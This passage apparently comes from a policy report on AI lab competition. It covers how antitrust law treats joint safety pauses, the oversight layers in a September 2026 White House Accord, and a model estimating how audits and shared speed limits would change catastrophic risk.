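Gan notes that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the Department of Justice judges qualifying joint ventures and standards work by a *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan would separate standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting such standards would be harmless. A company runs less antitrust risk by announcing a pause on its own than by making a promise that takes effect only when a named rival makes the same one, because the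 conditional promise is harder to distinguish from an offer. Companies would therefore be safer if a government approved or imposed the arrangement.

### What the White House Accord adds

In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies accepted four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. These commitments remain voluntary, and no court can enforce them. Gan points out that the accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

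Gan's model suggests that such audits could reduce risk but would not slow the race. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would feel safer and put all the rest into capability research. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. The model does not measure how well the auditing would work, so a very good auditor might achieve more.

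According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. That would require a company to have an auditor, but would not specify which finding should stop a training run or who would stop it. The accord also does not require companies to publish audit results, so if an auditor found that a company had passed a dangerous threshold, the other five signatories might not learn of it until the model went on sale.
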